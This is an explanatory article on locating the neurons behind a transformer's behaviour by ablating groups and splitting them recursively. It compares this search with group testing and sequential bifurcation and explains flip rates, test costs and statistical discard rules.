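# Finding the neurons behind a transformer's behaviour by repeatedly splitting groups

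## What does it mean to measure the causal effect of a group of neurons?

Large language models are neural networks, nearly all of a design called the transformer, and they compute their output by way of thousands or millions of internal numbers that researchers call neurons. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how those numbers produce a behaviour. A common first step is to find which neurons the behaviour needs, whether it is adding two numbers correctly or refusing a dangerous request. One way to do this is to disturb a large group of neurons all at once and see whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher splits the group, tests the parts, and goes on splitting until only single neurons remain. (The search splits groups of neurons, whereas "recursive partitioning" in statistics usually splits data.)

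*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this search at Google DeepMind. The fullest recent version is contrastive hierarchical ablation, from *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026). Both versions repeatedly measure how much the output changes when someone interferes with a given set of neurons. This measurement involves several choices, some of which can completely change the result.

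### Neurons inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the results to them, so the vector at each token position is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

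Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, for instance from "Eiffel Tower" to the end of the sentence, where the next word has to come. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step from one block of the model to the next as

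r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the residual stream, a is what the attention layer adds and m is what the MLP layer adds. After the last block the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous because an MLP layer works in two stages. It first expands the stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long, and passes each entry through a nonlinear function. Then it projects the long vector back down to the width of the stream. Some papers use "neuron" for an entry of the long vector (a *hidden MLP unit*), and others for an entry of the short vector added to the stream (an *MLP-output coordinate*). Kramár and colleagues work with hidden units, and Sovrano and colleagues with output coordinates. *The Quest for the Right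 Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), uses the word for both, though it notes that neurons in different locations often encode different types of features.

Every output coordinate is a weighted sum over all the hidden units of its layer, so overwriting one coordinate removes a small part of what each unit contributes, while overwriting one unit shifts nearly every coordinate a little. Hidden units are arguably the better place to look, because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, which makes an individual unit more likely to stand for something. This reason doesn't apply to coordinates of the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the sets of hidden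 units that accounted for the behaviour were about a hundred times smaller than the corresponding sets of output coordinates. Sovrano and colleagues state that their definition of a neuron depends on the chosen basis, so their results are evidence about output coordinates and do not carry over to hidden units without further tests.

A neuron also takes a separate value at every token position, and studies handle this differently. Kramár and colleagues count each unit at each position as a separate candidate. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) overwrites hidden units only at the last token of the prompt. Sovrano and colleagues overwrite a coordinate only while the model generates its answer, so their procedure would miss a neuron that matters only while the model processes the prompt.

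### Overwriting a group and comparing the outputs

A neuron can be active every time a behaviour occurs without contributing anything to it. To separate the two cases, researchers intervene. In a group intervention on a set of neurons A, the experimenter overwrites the values of all the neurons in A at once and lets the rest of the model compute its output from the altered values. The effect of the group is then

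I(A) = L(model with A replaced) − L(model unchanged)

where L is some number that summarises the output. Kramár and colleagues use this definition, average it over pairs of prompts where they have more than one, and then rank neurons by its size regardless of sign. Yavuz subtracts the other way round, so the sign of a reported effect means little until one has checked the convention.

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and L is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The numbers below are invented, and we assume that no other word has noticeable probability.

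| Neurons replaced | "Paris" logit minus "Rome" logit | Effect on that difference | Effect on log probability of "Paris" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – | – | Paris |
| First only | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.26 | Paris |
| Second only | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.15 | Paris |
| Both | −0.5 | −3.5 | −0.93 | Rome |

With the logit difference as L, the effect of the group is −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5.

### What to write in place of the old values

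The formula does not specify what to replace a neuron's value with. The simplest option is zero. Another is the neuron's average value over many prompts, which Sovrano and colleagues use in their main experiments, averaging over 256 prompts. Both are forms of ablation, which replaces the neuron's usual signal with something neutral. The third option, activation patching, uses the neuron's value on another, chosen prompt.

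Patching allows a more specific question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while values from an Italian version of the prompt identify those that deal with language. Zeros would disturb both. Zeros and averages may also be values the network never produces in normal use, so the output may change simply because the network is in a state it was never trained for. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) traces this argument to 2022 work by Chan and colleagues.

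The measured effect of a group of neurons can depend heavily on which values replace their own. Yavuz tested twelve hidden units in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting all twelve to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random units had almost no effect. Replacing the original twelve units' values with their values from *other* capital questions, or with their averages over those questions, also had almost no effect. The units' values barely changed between questions, typically differing from their mean by 0.12, against a typical magnitude of 2.53. The model depended on a constant signal from these units, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital such as Paris. Yavuz chose the units for their large effect under zeroing, so the example was partly selected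 to show this gap, but anyone who selects neurons by zeroing them risks choosing units like these.

Replacing neurons' values with values from other prompts can disrupt a model more than replacing them with averages or zeros. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the values of half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which otherwise predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 50% with averages, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with values from other inputs. Those inputs were random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, whereas Yavuz used questions of the same form, which probably explains most of the disagreement. The effect of a patched value depends on how closely its source prompt resembles the original.

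### How to score the output

The choice of L matters about as much. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because it changes smoothly, is close to a sum of what the model's parts add to the stream, and is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. But the difference can shrink either because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's rose, so they advise also looking at the two logits separately.

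Log probability, which Kramár and colleagues use with the sign reversed, flattens out once the model is nearly certain. In the table, replacing the first neuron removes two thirds of the lead that "Paris" has over "Rome" but lowers the log probability by only 0.26. Raw probability has the same flaw, and it also has little room to fall when it is already low. Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran into this second problem in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, when they restored parts of a model one at a time to bring back a correct answer. One attention head in GPT-2 small works against the correct answer, so restoring it should lower that answer's probability. But the probability was already only 0.03 on average, so the head showed up only when they measured the logit difference.

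The coarsest measure records only success or failure. By this measure, neither neuron in the table has any effect alone, but the pair together has a total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no score can hide real contributors that fail to cross the threshold, or give all the credit to the one that happens to cross it. Sovrano and colleagues still use it because it works for answers of any length and for behaviours with no single correct token, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce harmful content). Averaged over many prompts, it becomes the share of prompts whose outcome flips.

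### Necessary or sufficient

If removing a group breaks a behaviour, the group was necessary for that behaviour, at least on those prompts and with those replacement values. Researchers use a separate test for whether the group is enough to produce the behaviour. They start from a run where the behaviour is absent, set the group's neurons to their values from a run where it occurs, and check whether the behaviour appears.

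Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give very different results. In the first, the output requires components X and Y together, so corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In the second, either X or Y is enough, so restoring either one brings the output back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. A researcher who ablated components one at a time in the second circuit would conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both destroys the behaviour. Besides saving time, intervening on groups can therefore reveal effects that single-component ablations miss.

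A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the group and ablates every other candidate. Arora and colleagues ran this test and its reverse on subject-verb agreement. Keeping only about 200 hidden units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and ablating those units did nearly as much damage as ablating all the candidates. Few groups pass both tests so clearly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines wrong plus and minus signs in models' mathematics and finds that the late MLP layers behind them are necessary but not sufficient. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A search that ablates groups of neurons on successful prompts provides evidence only of necessity.

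### The cost of testing one neuron at a time

The obvious way to find the important neurons is an exhaustive sweep, which intervenes on each candidate separately. Each intervention needs its own forward pass, or one complete run of the model on one prompt, and the whole sweep must be repeated for every prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes a second, the sweep would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

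Ignoring positions and using a smaller model greatly reduces the number of candidates. Sovrano and colleagues had 43,008 candidate output coordinates in their arithmetic experiments on Qwen2-1.5B. With up to 128 prompts per test, a sweep still takes as many as 5.5 million runs, and they completed sweeps for only one configuration per combination of task, model and direction of change. Testing every possible group is feasible only for tiny sets. Yavuz could measure all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, but forty neurons have more than a trillion subsets.

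A search through groups gets around this by drawing conclusions about neurons that nobody has tested individually. If a group of a thousand has almost no effect, the search discards all thousand after one test. That step is sound only if the effect of a group says something about the effects of its members, and the simplest assumption of this kind is additivity:

I(A) = the sum of I({n}) over all neurons n in A

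Kramár and colleagues assume that effects are approximately additive for all the group-based methods they compare. In the table, the effects on the logit difference are exactly additive, since −2.0 and −1.5 add up to −3.5. For the log probability, the two separate effects add up to less than half of the joint one, and for success or failure additivity fails entirely. Additivity therefore depends on the chosen measure as well as on the neurons.

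In a real network, a group's effect need not equal the sum of its members' separate effects, however the effect is measured. Sovrano and colleagues note that the changes add up where the experimenter inserts them, because the residual stream is a sum, but later layers then put them through softmax, normalisation and other nonlinear functions. The gap can be large. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that zeroing eight first-layer attention heads together lowered the output measure by 2.80 at one point in training, while their separate effects summed to 0.078. By the end of training, the two figures were 1.56 and 1.33.

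Even if effects added exactly, discarding a group could still be unsafe. Two neurons with effects of +2 and −2 add up to zero, so a search that tested only the pair would discard both. The search needs a group's effect to be at least as large as that of its strongest member. This holds when effects are additive and all have the same sign. It also holds when effects overlap heavily, provided the group flips every prompt that any of its members would flip alone. Contrastive hierarchical ablation relies on this second, weaker condition when it discards a group.

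## How does a search go from a large group down to single neurons?

At each step, the search compares a group's effect with a threshold the researcher has chosen, such as changing the outcome on a fifth of the prompts. It discards groups below the threshold and splits each of the others in half. A single neuron that reaches the threshold counts as strong.

```
search(group):
    measure the group's effect
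    if the effect is below the threshold:
        return nothing
    if the group is a single neuron:
        return that neuron
    split the group into two halves, A and B
    return search(A) + search(B)
```

Contrastive hierarchical ablation has this form. Sovrano and colleagues run it on each layer separately. They estimate effects from a limited number of prompts, so they use a statistical bound on the effect instead of the plain comparison.

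A test here means one measurement of one group's effect, regardless of how many prompts the researcher uses. A group tests positive if its effect reaches the threshold.

### Counting the tests

Suppose that only neuron 11 out of 16 is strong, and that a group tests positive exactly when it contains neuron 11.

| Level | Groups tested | Positive group | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 1–16 | 1 |
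| 2 | 1–8, 9–16 | 9–16 | 3 |
| 3 | 9–12, 13–16 | 9–12 | 5 |
| 4 | 9–10, 11–12 | 11–12 | 7 |
| 5 | 11, 12 | 11 | 9 |

The search splits four groups here and needs 9 tests, while a sweep would need 16. Each split adds two tests, one for each half, so the total is always 1 + 2p, where p is the number of groups split.

The saving disappears quickly as strong neurons become more common. Two strong neurons in opposite halves require seven splits and 15 tests, and three that are well spread out can require nine splits and 19 tests, which is more than the sweep needs. But if the two strong neurons are numbers 11 and 12, the search still needs only 9 tests, because it splits the same four groups as before.

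In the worst case, every group tests positive. Breaking N neurons into singles takes N − 1 splits, and each split adds two tests to the initial test of the whole group, so the search makes 1 + 2(N − 1) = 2N − 1 tests. For 16 neurons that is 31 tests, nearly twice the sweep's 16, because the search tests every neuron individually as well as all the larger groups.

### The ideal cost and its condition

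The general formula comes from counting splits. Suppose that k of the N neurons are strong, that both numbers are powers of two, and that the strong neurons are as far apart as possible. Near the top of the tree every group contains a strong neuron, so the search splits 1 group, then 2, then 4, and so on until it has k groups. That makes k − 1 splits. From there on each strong neuron is in a different group, so each further level costs k splits, and it takes log₂(N/k) levels to get down to single neurons. Therefore

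p = k − 1 + k log₂(N/k)

tests = 1 + 2p = 2k log₂(N/k) + 2k − 1

With N = 16 and k = 1 this gives 9 again. The number of tests is of order k log(N/k) + k, as Sovrano and colleagues state for their search in the ideal case. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of strong neurons, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates while k stays the same adds 2k tests. The worst-case advantage ends when one neuron in eight is strong, because the search then needs N − 1 tests, practically the same as a sweep.

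The search assumes that a group tests positive exactly when it contains a strong neuron. Every group with a strong neuron must test positive, or the search will discard that neuron along with its group. Groups without one must test negative so that the search doesn't waste tests on splitting them.

The search discards any group that tests negative, so if that group contains a strong neuron, the neuron is lost for good. Sovrano and colleagues prove that their search reaches every strong neuron if this never happens and the statistical bounds hold. A group without a strong neuron can also test positive, which only wastes time. For example, suppose each of 16 neurons flips a different 6% of the prompts and the threshold is 20%, so no neuron is strong. All 16 together flip 96%, each group of eight flips 48%, and each group of four flips 24%, so the search keeps splitting until it reaches pairs,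 which flip 12%. It has then run 15 tests and found nothing. A behaviour that depends on many small contributions can therefore take many tests to search, even when the search makes no mistakes.

### Group testing

Testing many things at once predates language models by decades. In the 1940s the United States Army was screening recruits for syphilis, and nearly all the blood tests came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed testing the mixed blood of several recruits. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive one means somebody in it has the disease. His proposal founded the field of group testing, whose mathematics Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) survey in *Group Testing*.

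Dorfman's procedure had only two stages. It tested pools, then individually tested everyone in each positive pool. If k of n people are infected, the best pool size is √(n/k), and the procedure then needs at most 2√(nk) tests. Milton Sobel and Phyllis Groll later introduced recursive splitting, which is the same idea as the search for neurons but uses fewer tests. Once a group has tested positive, it's enough to test one half, because if that half is negative, the other half must contain an infected person.

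In the example with 16 neurons, the shortcut finds number 11 in five tests: 1–16 (positive), 1–8 (negative), 9–12 (positive), 9–10 (negative) and 11 (positive). Neurons 12 to 16 have only been tested in groups that included 11, so they still need to be ruled out. One more test clears all five, for a total of six tests instead of nine.

Testing only one half of a group and inferring the other half's effect is risky for neurons. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model's answer changed only when both neurons were replaced, so it would be wrong to test one, find no effect and conclude that the other was responsible. Contrastive hierarchical ablation avoids this error by testing both halves of every group it splits, which roughly doubles the computation.

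Recursive splitting is also inefficient when it starts with a very large group, as Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013) describe in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*. Such a group almost certainly contains a defective item (the field's term for whatever the search is looking for), so a positive result provides very little information. A yes-or-no test is most informative when both answers are equally likely. Frank Hwang's 1972 generalized binary splitting algorithm therefore starts with groups whose size is a power of two, chosen to give a roughly even chance of a positive result. If a group is negative, the algorithm discards it. If a group of 2^α items is positive, α further tests find one defective item.

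Hwang's algorithm is close to the best possible. T yes-or-no tests can produce at most 2^T sequences of results, and each possible set of k defective items must produce a different one. Any method guaranteed to find the defective items therefore needs at least log₂ C(N, k) tests, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Hwang's algorithm needs at most k more tests than this lower bound.

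To see the difference in practice, suppose that 40 of the 43,008 candidate coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B are strong and that the ideal condition holds.

| Method | Tests needed at most | With N = 43,008 and k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | N | 43,008 |
| Dorfman's two stages | 2√(Nk) | about 2,620 |
| Recursive splitting, both halves tested | about 2k log₂(N/k) + 2k | about 900 |
| Repeated binary splitting, one half tested | k⌈log₂ N⌉ | 640 |
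| Hwang's algorithm | log₂ C(N, k) + k | about 497 |
| Theoretical minimum | log₂ C(N, k) | about 457 |

Most of the gain comes from testing neurons in groups, and further refinements matter much less. In this example, a random group of about 745 neurons has an even chance of containing a strong neuron. A search that began with all 43,008 would therefore nearly waste its first few tests, but those would be only a few out of 900.

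Several of these guarantees assume that the experimenter knows k, but k is unknown for neurons before the search. Repeated binary splitting can work without knowing k by testing all the remaining items together after each discovery to see whether any are defective. This adds about one test per defective item.

Recursive methods also need each result before they can choose the next group. A design that fixes all its groups in advance can test them in parallel, which suits the hardware used for language models. One simple such design assigns items to groups at random and rules out every item that appears in a group that tests negative. According to a bound quoted by Baldassini and colleagues, it would need about 1,500 tests in the example to keep the chance of any error below 5%. That is more than recursive splitting needs, but a small fraction of the number needed for a sweep.

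Group testing is useful because infected soldiers, or strong neurons, are rare. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that when at least 36.9% of items are defective, no procedure that must always be right can guarantee fewer tests than testing every item individually.

Testing pooled blood samples can miss an infected one, much as testing groups of neurons can miss a strong one. Aldridge and colleagues mention that many healthy samples could dilute an infected one until the test no longer detects it. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) covers items that cancel the effect of defective ones, so a group containing both can test negative. Neurons with opposite effects can cancel each other in the same way.

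### Sequential bifurcation

Computer simulation offers a closer precedent in one respect, because the effect of a neuron can be large or small, whereas a soldier either has syphilis or doesn't. A simulation of a factory or the climate may have hundreds of adjustable inputs, called factors, and each run may take hours. *Sequential Bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) proposed finding the important factors by changing many of them together and splitting the groups that had a large effect. *Searching for important factors in simulation models with many factors* (Bettonvil and Kleijnen, 1997) applied the method to a simulation of the greenhouse effect and identified as important some factors that the ecological experts had thought unimportant.

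In its basic form, the method assumes that effects add up and that their signs are known. For each factor, the researcher picks a low and a high value so that moving from low to high never reduces the expected output. The effects in a group then can't cancel each other out, so no member can have a larger effect than its group.

In *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003) demonstrate the method on a simulation of an Ericsson supply chain with 92 factors and weekly cost as its output. The cost averaged about 4.0 million with all factors low and 34.0 million with all factors high. The method defines an effect as half the difference, so the total effect was about 15.0 million. They then set factors 1 to 79 high and the other 13 low, which gave a cost of 9.3 million. From this single new setting they could calculate the effects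 of both subgroups, 2.6 million for the 79 factors and 12.4 million for the 13.

If effects add, the effect of one half is the whole group's effect minus that of the other half, so each split needs one new measurement instead of two, as in group testing. In one search, running 21 settings five times each to average out random variation produced a shortlist of 11 important factors. The smallest effect on the list was about 242,000, and no factor left off it could have an estimated effect above about 12,800.

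Kleijnen and colleagues suspected that the factors also interacted, so they repeated the analysis with twice as many settings, adding a mirror image of each one in which every high factor becomes low and every low factor becomes high. When they combined the two results, the effects of interactions between pairs cancelled out and only the separate effects remained. The shortlist stayed the same, though the sizes of the effects changed. The method could still miss two factors that matter only in combination, so they assumed that a factor with no effect of its own has no interactions either.

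The assumption about signs is much harder to justify for neurons. An engineer usually knows that faster transport will reduce the stock waiting in a factory, but there is no comparable way to know whether replacing a neuron will make the right answer more or less likely. Kleijnen and colleagues recommend testing factors of unknown sign individually. For a language model, that would mean going back to the sweep, which tests every neuron one at a time.

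### Ranking groups under a fixed budget

To use a threshold, a researcher must decide in advance what counts as a large effect. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by looking for the neurons with the largest effects, and they limit the search to a fixed number of tests. They compare two designs, which they call Blocks and Hierarchical.

Blocks is close to Dorfman's procedure. It shuffles the neurons into blocks of a fixed size, tests every block, and ranks the blocks by the size of their effects, ignoring the sign. It then opens the strongest block, tests each of its neurons individually, moves on to the next strongest, and continues until the budget runs out. (The published pseudocode starts its count of spent tests at the budget minus the number of blocks. This looks like a slip, because at that point the algorithm has spent one test per block.)

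The main choice is the block size. Small blocks are cheap to open, but there are many of them to test first. Large blocks are quick to test, but opening one means testing many irrelevant neurons. If the blocks have B members and the search has to open m of them, the total is

tests = N/B + mB

If the 43,008 candidates include 40 strong neurons in 40 different blocks, and those blocks all rank at the top, blocks of 8 require 5,376 tests for the blocks and 320 for the members of the top 40. Blocks of 256 require only 168 tests for the blocks but 10,240 for the members. Blocks of 32 require 2,624 tests in total, close to the minimum, which occurs at a block size of B = √(N/m) for N candidates and m strong neurons. The Blocks method can beat recursive splitting on a small problem, such as finding one strong neuron among 16, which takes 8 tests with blocks of four. With one strong neuron among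 a million, however, it takes 2,000 tests, while recursive splitting takes about 41.

Hierarchical avoids having to choose a block size by nesting small blocks inside larger ones. It keeps a priority queue, a list from which the algorithm always takes the highest-priority item.

```
put every top-level block in the queue with infinite priority
repeat until the budget runs out or the queue is empty:
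    take out the block with the highest priority
    measure its effect, ignoring the sign
    if the block is a single neuron:
        record the neuron and its effect
    otherwise:
        put its sub-blocks in the queue, each with priority
        min(effect of the block, priority of the block)
```

The top-level blocks have infinite priority, so the algorithm tests them all first. It then ranks each untested sub-block by the effect of the block it came from. If a block has a small effect, its sub-blocks go towards the back of the queue rather than being discarded, and the algorithm may run out of budget before testing them. With an unlimited budget it would test every group, which takes 2N − 1 tests for repeated halving.

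A search can split a block into more than two sub-blocks. Splitting a block of 16 neurons into four sub-blocks of four, and then the positive sub-block into single neurons, takes 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 tests, the same as repeated halving. But it takes three rounds instead of five, and the tests within a round can run at the same time.

The minimum in the last line of the pseudocode keeps a sub-block from having a higher priority than the block it came from. This matters because, in practice, Kramár and colleagues test blocks in batches, and a batch may include blocks from much further down the queue. If the algorithm tested one block at a time, the minimum would make little difference, because the block it had just removed would already rank at least as high as everything left in the queue.

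Suppose a batch contains one block with priority 10 and a measured effect of 6, and another with priority 2 and a measured effect of 12. (An effect can exceed the priority because the priority came from a larger block, in which members with opposite effects may have cancelled.) If the algorithm tested one block at a time, it would explore the first block's sub-blocks before testing the second block. Without the minimum, the second block's sub-blocks would enter the queue with priority 12 and jump ahead, and if this happened often, some blocks could wait a long time. With the minimum, those sub-blocks enter with priority 2. Kramár and colleagues state that, as a result, the algorithm tests every block at most L batches later than it would if it tested blocks one by one, where L is the number of levels. The drawback is that the algorithm doesn't immediately follow up an unexpectedly large effect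 in a low-priority block.

Both designs measure effects on each prompt pair separately, so the compute they need grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Kramár and colleagues particularly recommend Blocks for a single pair, and for cases where faster gradient-based estimates may be unreliable, because its results are easy to interpret.

### What an unfinished search can guarantee

Threshold pruning and best-first search, which always takes the most promising group next, differ most when the researcher has to stop early.

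A threshold search that runs to the end reports every strong neuron, provided that no group containing one ever tests negative. If it stops early, the results depend on the order in which it searched the groups. The recursive version finishes one half before starting the other, so an interrupted search may have found several neurons just above the threshold in the first half before reaching the strongest neuron of all in the second. The neurons it reported are still strong, and the groups it discarded are still safe to ignore, but any of the remaining neurons could be strong or weak.

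Best-first search reaches the most promising neurons early. In the Ericsson study, Kleijnen and colleagues identified the most important factor after ten steps and the next one after sixteen. An unfinished search also gives an upper bound on the effect of any untested neuron, provided no neuron can have a larger effect than a group that contains it. Once the top-level blocks have been measured, this bound is the highest priority left in the queue. If that priority is 3 and the search has found five neurons with effects above 3, no untested neuron can be in the top five.

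This bound fails when the effects of neurons in a group cancel out, because a group containing strong neurons may then end up at the back of the queue. A threshold search would discard that group permanently, but a best-first search can still find the strong neurons if its budget is large enough.

A search can combine the two approaches by exploring the most promising group first and stopping when the highest priority in the queue falls below a threshold. If the measurements are exact, this search tests the same groups as threshold pruning and finds the same neurons. If the researcher has to interrupt it, it will already have explored the groups that looked strongest.

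## How is a group's effect estimated, and when is the group discarded?

Contrastive hierarchical ablation (CHA) estimates each group's effect from a few dozen prompts, and a group that has little effect on those may matter on others. CHA therefore discards a group only if even a deliberately high estimate of its effect is below the threshold.

### From prompts to a flip rate

CHA starts by running the unaltered model on every prompt and labelling each outcome as a success or a failure. For arithmetic, Sovrano and colleagues let the model write up to six tokens, taking the most likely token at each step, and compare the resulting number with the correct answer. For jailbreaks, another language model judges whether the completion is harmful, and a harmful completion counts as a success. They then keep only prompts with the same starting outcome, for example only the sums the model gets right.

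A rule such as "the first operand is divisible by 3" divides these prompts into two slices, one where the rule holds and one where it doesn't. If the model has a special method for sums that satisfy the rule, the neurons that implement it should matter more on the first slice.

Next comes the ablation. CHA overwrites every MLP-output coordinate in the group with its position-wise mean. This is a separate average for each position in the answer, so at the second answer token a coordinate takes its average value at second answer tokens. The model then generates its answers again, and the flip rate on a slice S is

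δ_S(A) = (prompts in S whose outcome changes when group A is ablated) / (prompts in S)

Two numbers summarise the flip rates δ₊ and δ₋ on the two slices:

strength = the larger of δ₊ and δ₋

selectivity = the difference between δ₊ and δ₋, ignoring the sign

For example, ablating one coordinate in layer 26 of Qwen2-7B flipped about 10% of the correct sums on one slice and 46% on the other, so its strength was 46% and its selectivity 36 percentage points. Ablating a coordinate in layer 4 flipped 97% and 100%. Its strength was therefore 100%, but its selectivity was only 3 points, because the model could hardly do any sums without it.

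CHA searches by strength alone and records selectivity for later analysis, so its list includes both coordinates. Using the larger of the two rates keeps specialised neurons that an average would discard. For example, a neuron that flips 30% of one slice and none of the other would average 15%, which is below a threshold of 20%.

### Why each direction needs its own search

If the prompts had mixed starting outcomes, an ablation that broke ten correct answers and repaired ten wrong ones would leave the model's accuracy unchanged. Filtering by starting outcome prevents this, because every change is then in the same direction. The flip rate therefore applies only to the eligible prompts. GPT-J gets about 2% of the arithmetic prompts right, so an ablation that flipped all its correct answers would change the outcome on only about 2% of the full set.

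The neurons that can turn a failure into a success may differ from those that can turn a success into a failure. When Sovrano and colleagues tested every candidate coordinate in Qwen2-7B individually, 140 counted as strong for turning jailbreaks into safe answers, but only 8 for the reverse. They suggest that several redundant safety mechanisms may support a refusal, so removing one neuron rarely undoes it. A group's effect may also be a reliable guide to its members' effects in one direction but not the other, so the researchers don't treat evidence from one direction as support for the other.

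### Counting flips instead of measuring log probability

Whether an ablation flips the answer to a prompt depends on the model's margin, which is the right answer's logit minus its rival's. Yavuz shows this with questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but small models often stop halfway and answer Simba, the main character. Yavuz selected twelve hidden MLP units in each of three models and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The margin shrank smoothly as more units were overwritten, but the preferred answer changed only when the margin was gone, which took at least four units in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

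A flip rate therefore depends on the prompts as much as on the neuron. Suppose ablating a coordinate lowers the margin by one logit on every prompt. Its flip rate is then the share of prompts with a margin below one, which might be zero for easy sums and high for difficult ones.

An average change in log probability would reflect the coordinate's effect in both cases, but a few extreme prompts can dominate it. A fall of 12.8 on one prompt out of 64 moves the average by 0.2, as much as a fall of 0.2 on every prompt. A flip rate counts each prompt at most once. Because each prompt either flips or doesn't, there is also an exact bound on the true flip rate that requires no assumptions about how large effects tend to be.

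Like any yes-or-no score, a flip rate misses neurons whose ablation weakens an answer without changing it, but a continuous measure can miss them too. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), the median effect of ablating a single hidden unit on the model's loss was about a quarter of the smallest change that could be distinguished from rounding error.

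### The rule for discarding a group

Seeing no flips among 64 prompts doesn't prove that the true flip rate is zero. CHA uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, a standard method from 1934, to work out how high the rate could plausibly be. The bound is the rate at which a result this low, or lower, would have a probability of exactly α/2. Sovrano and colleagues set α at 5% for each group and split it between the two slices, which leaves 2.5% for each. With no flips in 64 prompts, the bound p satisfies

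(1 − p)⁶⁴ = 0.025

so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/64), or about 5.6%. In general, for x flips in n prompts, it satisfies

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summing over i from 0 to x

CHA computes a bound for each slice and discards the group if the larger bound is below 20%. The main experiments use up to 64 prompts per slice.

| Flips out of 64, on the slice with more flips | Measured flip rate | Upper bound | Decision |
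|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.6% | Discard |
| 1 | 1.6% | 8.4% | Discard |
| 3 | 4.7% | 13.1% | Discard |
| 6 | 9.4% | 19.3% | Discard |
| 7 | 10.9% | 21.2% | Keep |

With full slices, CHA keeps a group if it flips at least seven of the 64 prompts on either slice. The cutoff for the measured rate is therefore about 11%, although the nominal threshold is 20%.

This leniency makes sense for large groups, where a wrong discard is much more costly than a few extra tests. If the prompts were a random sample, a group that truly flipped 20% of one slice and none of the other would produce six or fewer flips only 1.8% of the time. (Sovrano and colleagues choose their prompts to cover a wide range of cases rather than at random, so such probabilities are only approximate.)

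Smaller slices make the rule even more lenient. With 16 prompts in a slice, zero flips still give an upper bound of 20.6%, so CHA could not discard any group. This can happen with rare behaviours, because the model must produce enough examples of the starting outcome.

The 20% threshold is a practical choice. Sovrano and colleagues wanted it to exceed small random fluctuations but still keep moderately strong neurons. On arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B, raising it to 50% reduced the average number of group tests from 824 to 225 and the number of rule-bearing neurons from 37 to 15. A neuron is rule-bearing if the researchers can extract a readable rule that predicts which prompts its ablation will flip.

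### How single neurons get onto the list

CHA applies the same upper bound to single neurons. This is harder to justify than it is for groups, because a single neuron can't be split further and CHA adds any neuron that passes directly to the list of strong neurons. A neuron with a measured flip rate of 11% can therefore count as strong even when the threshold is 20%.

Sovrano and colleagues report the measurements for several individual coordinates in Qwen2-7B on arithmetic. They chose these coordinates to illustrate unusual cases, so the mix isn't typical of the full list.

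| Coordinate | Flips where the rule holds | Flips where it doesn't | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, first | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 4, second | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| Layer 4, third | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| Layer 26, A | 3% | 19% | 30% |
| Layer 26, B | 3% | 20% | 32% |
| Layer 12 (wrong answers becoming right) | 30% | 8% | 42% |

Three of these six coordinates have measured strengths below 20%. Their true strengths could still be above 20%, but the data don't show that they are.

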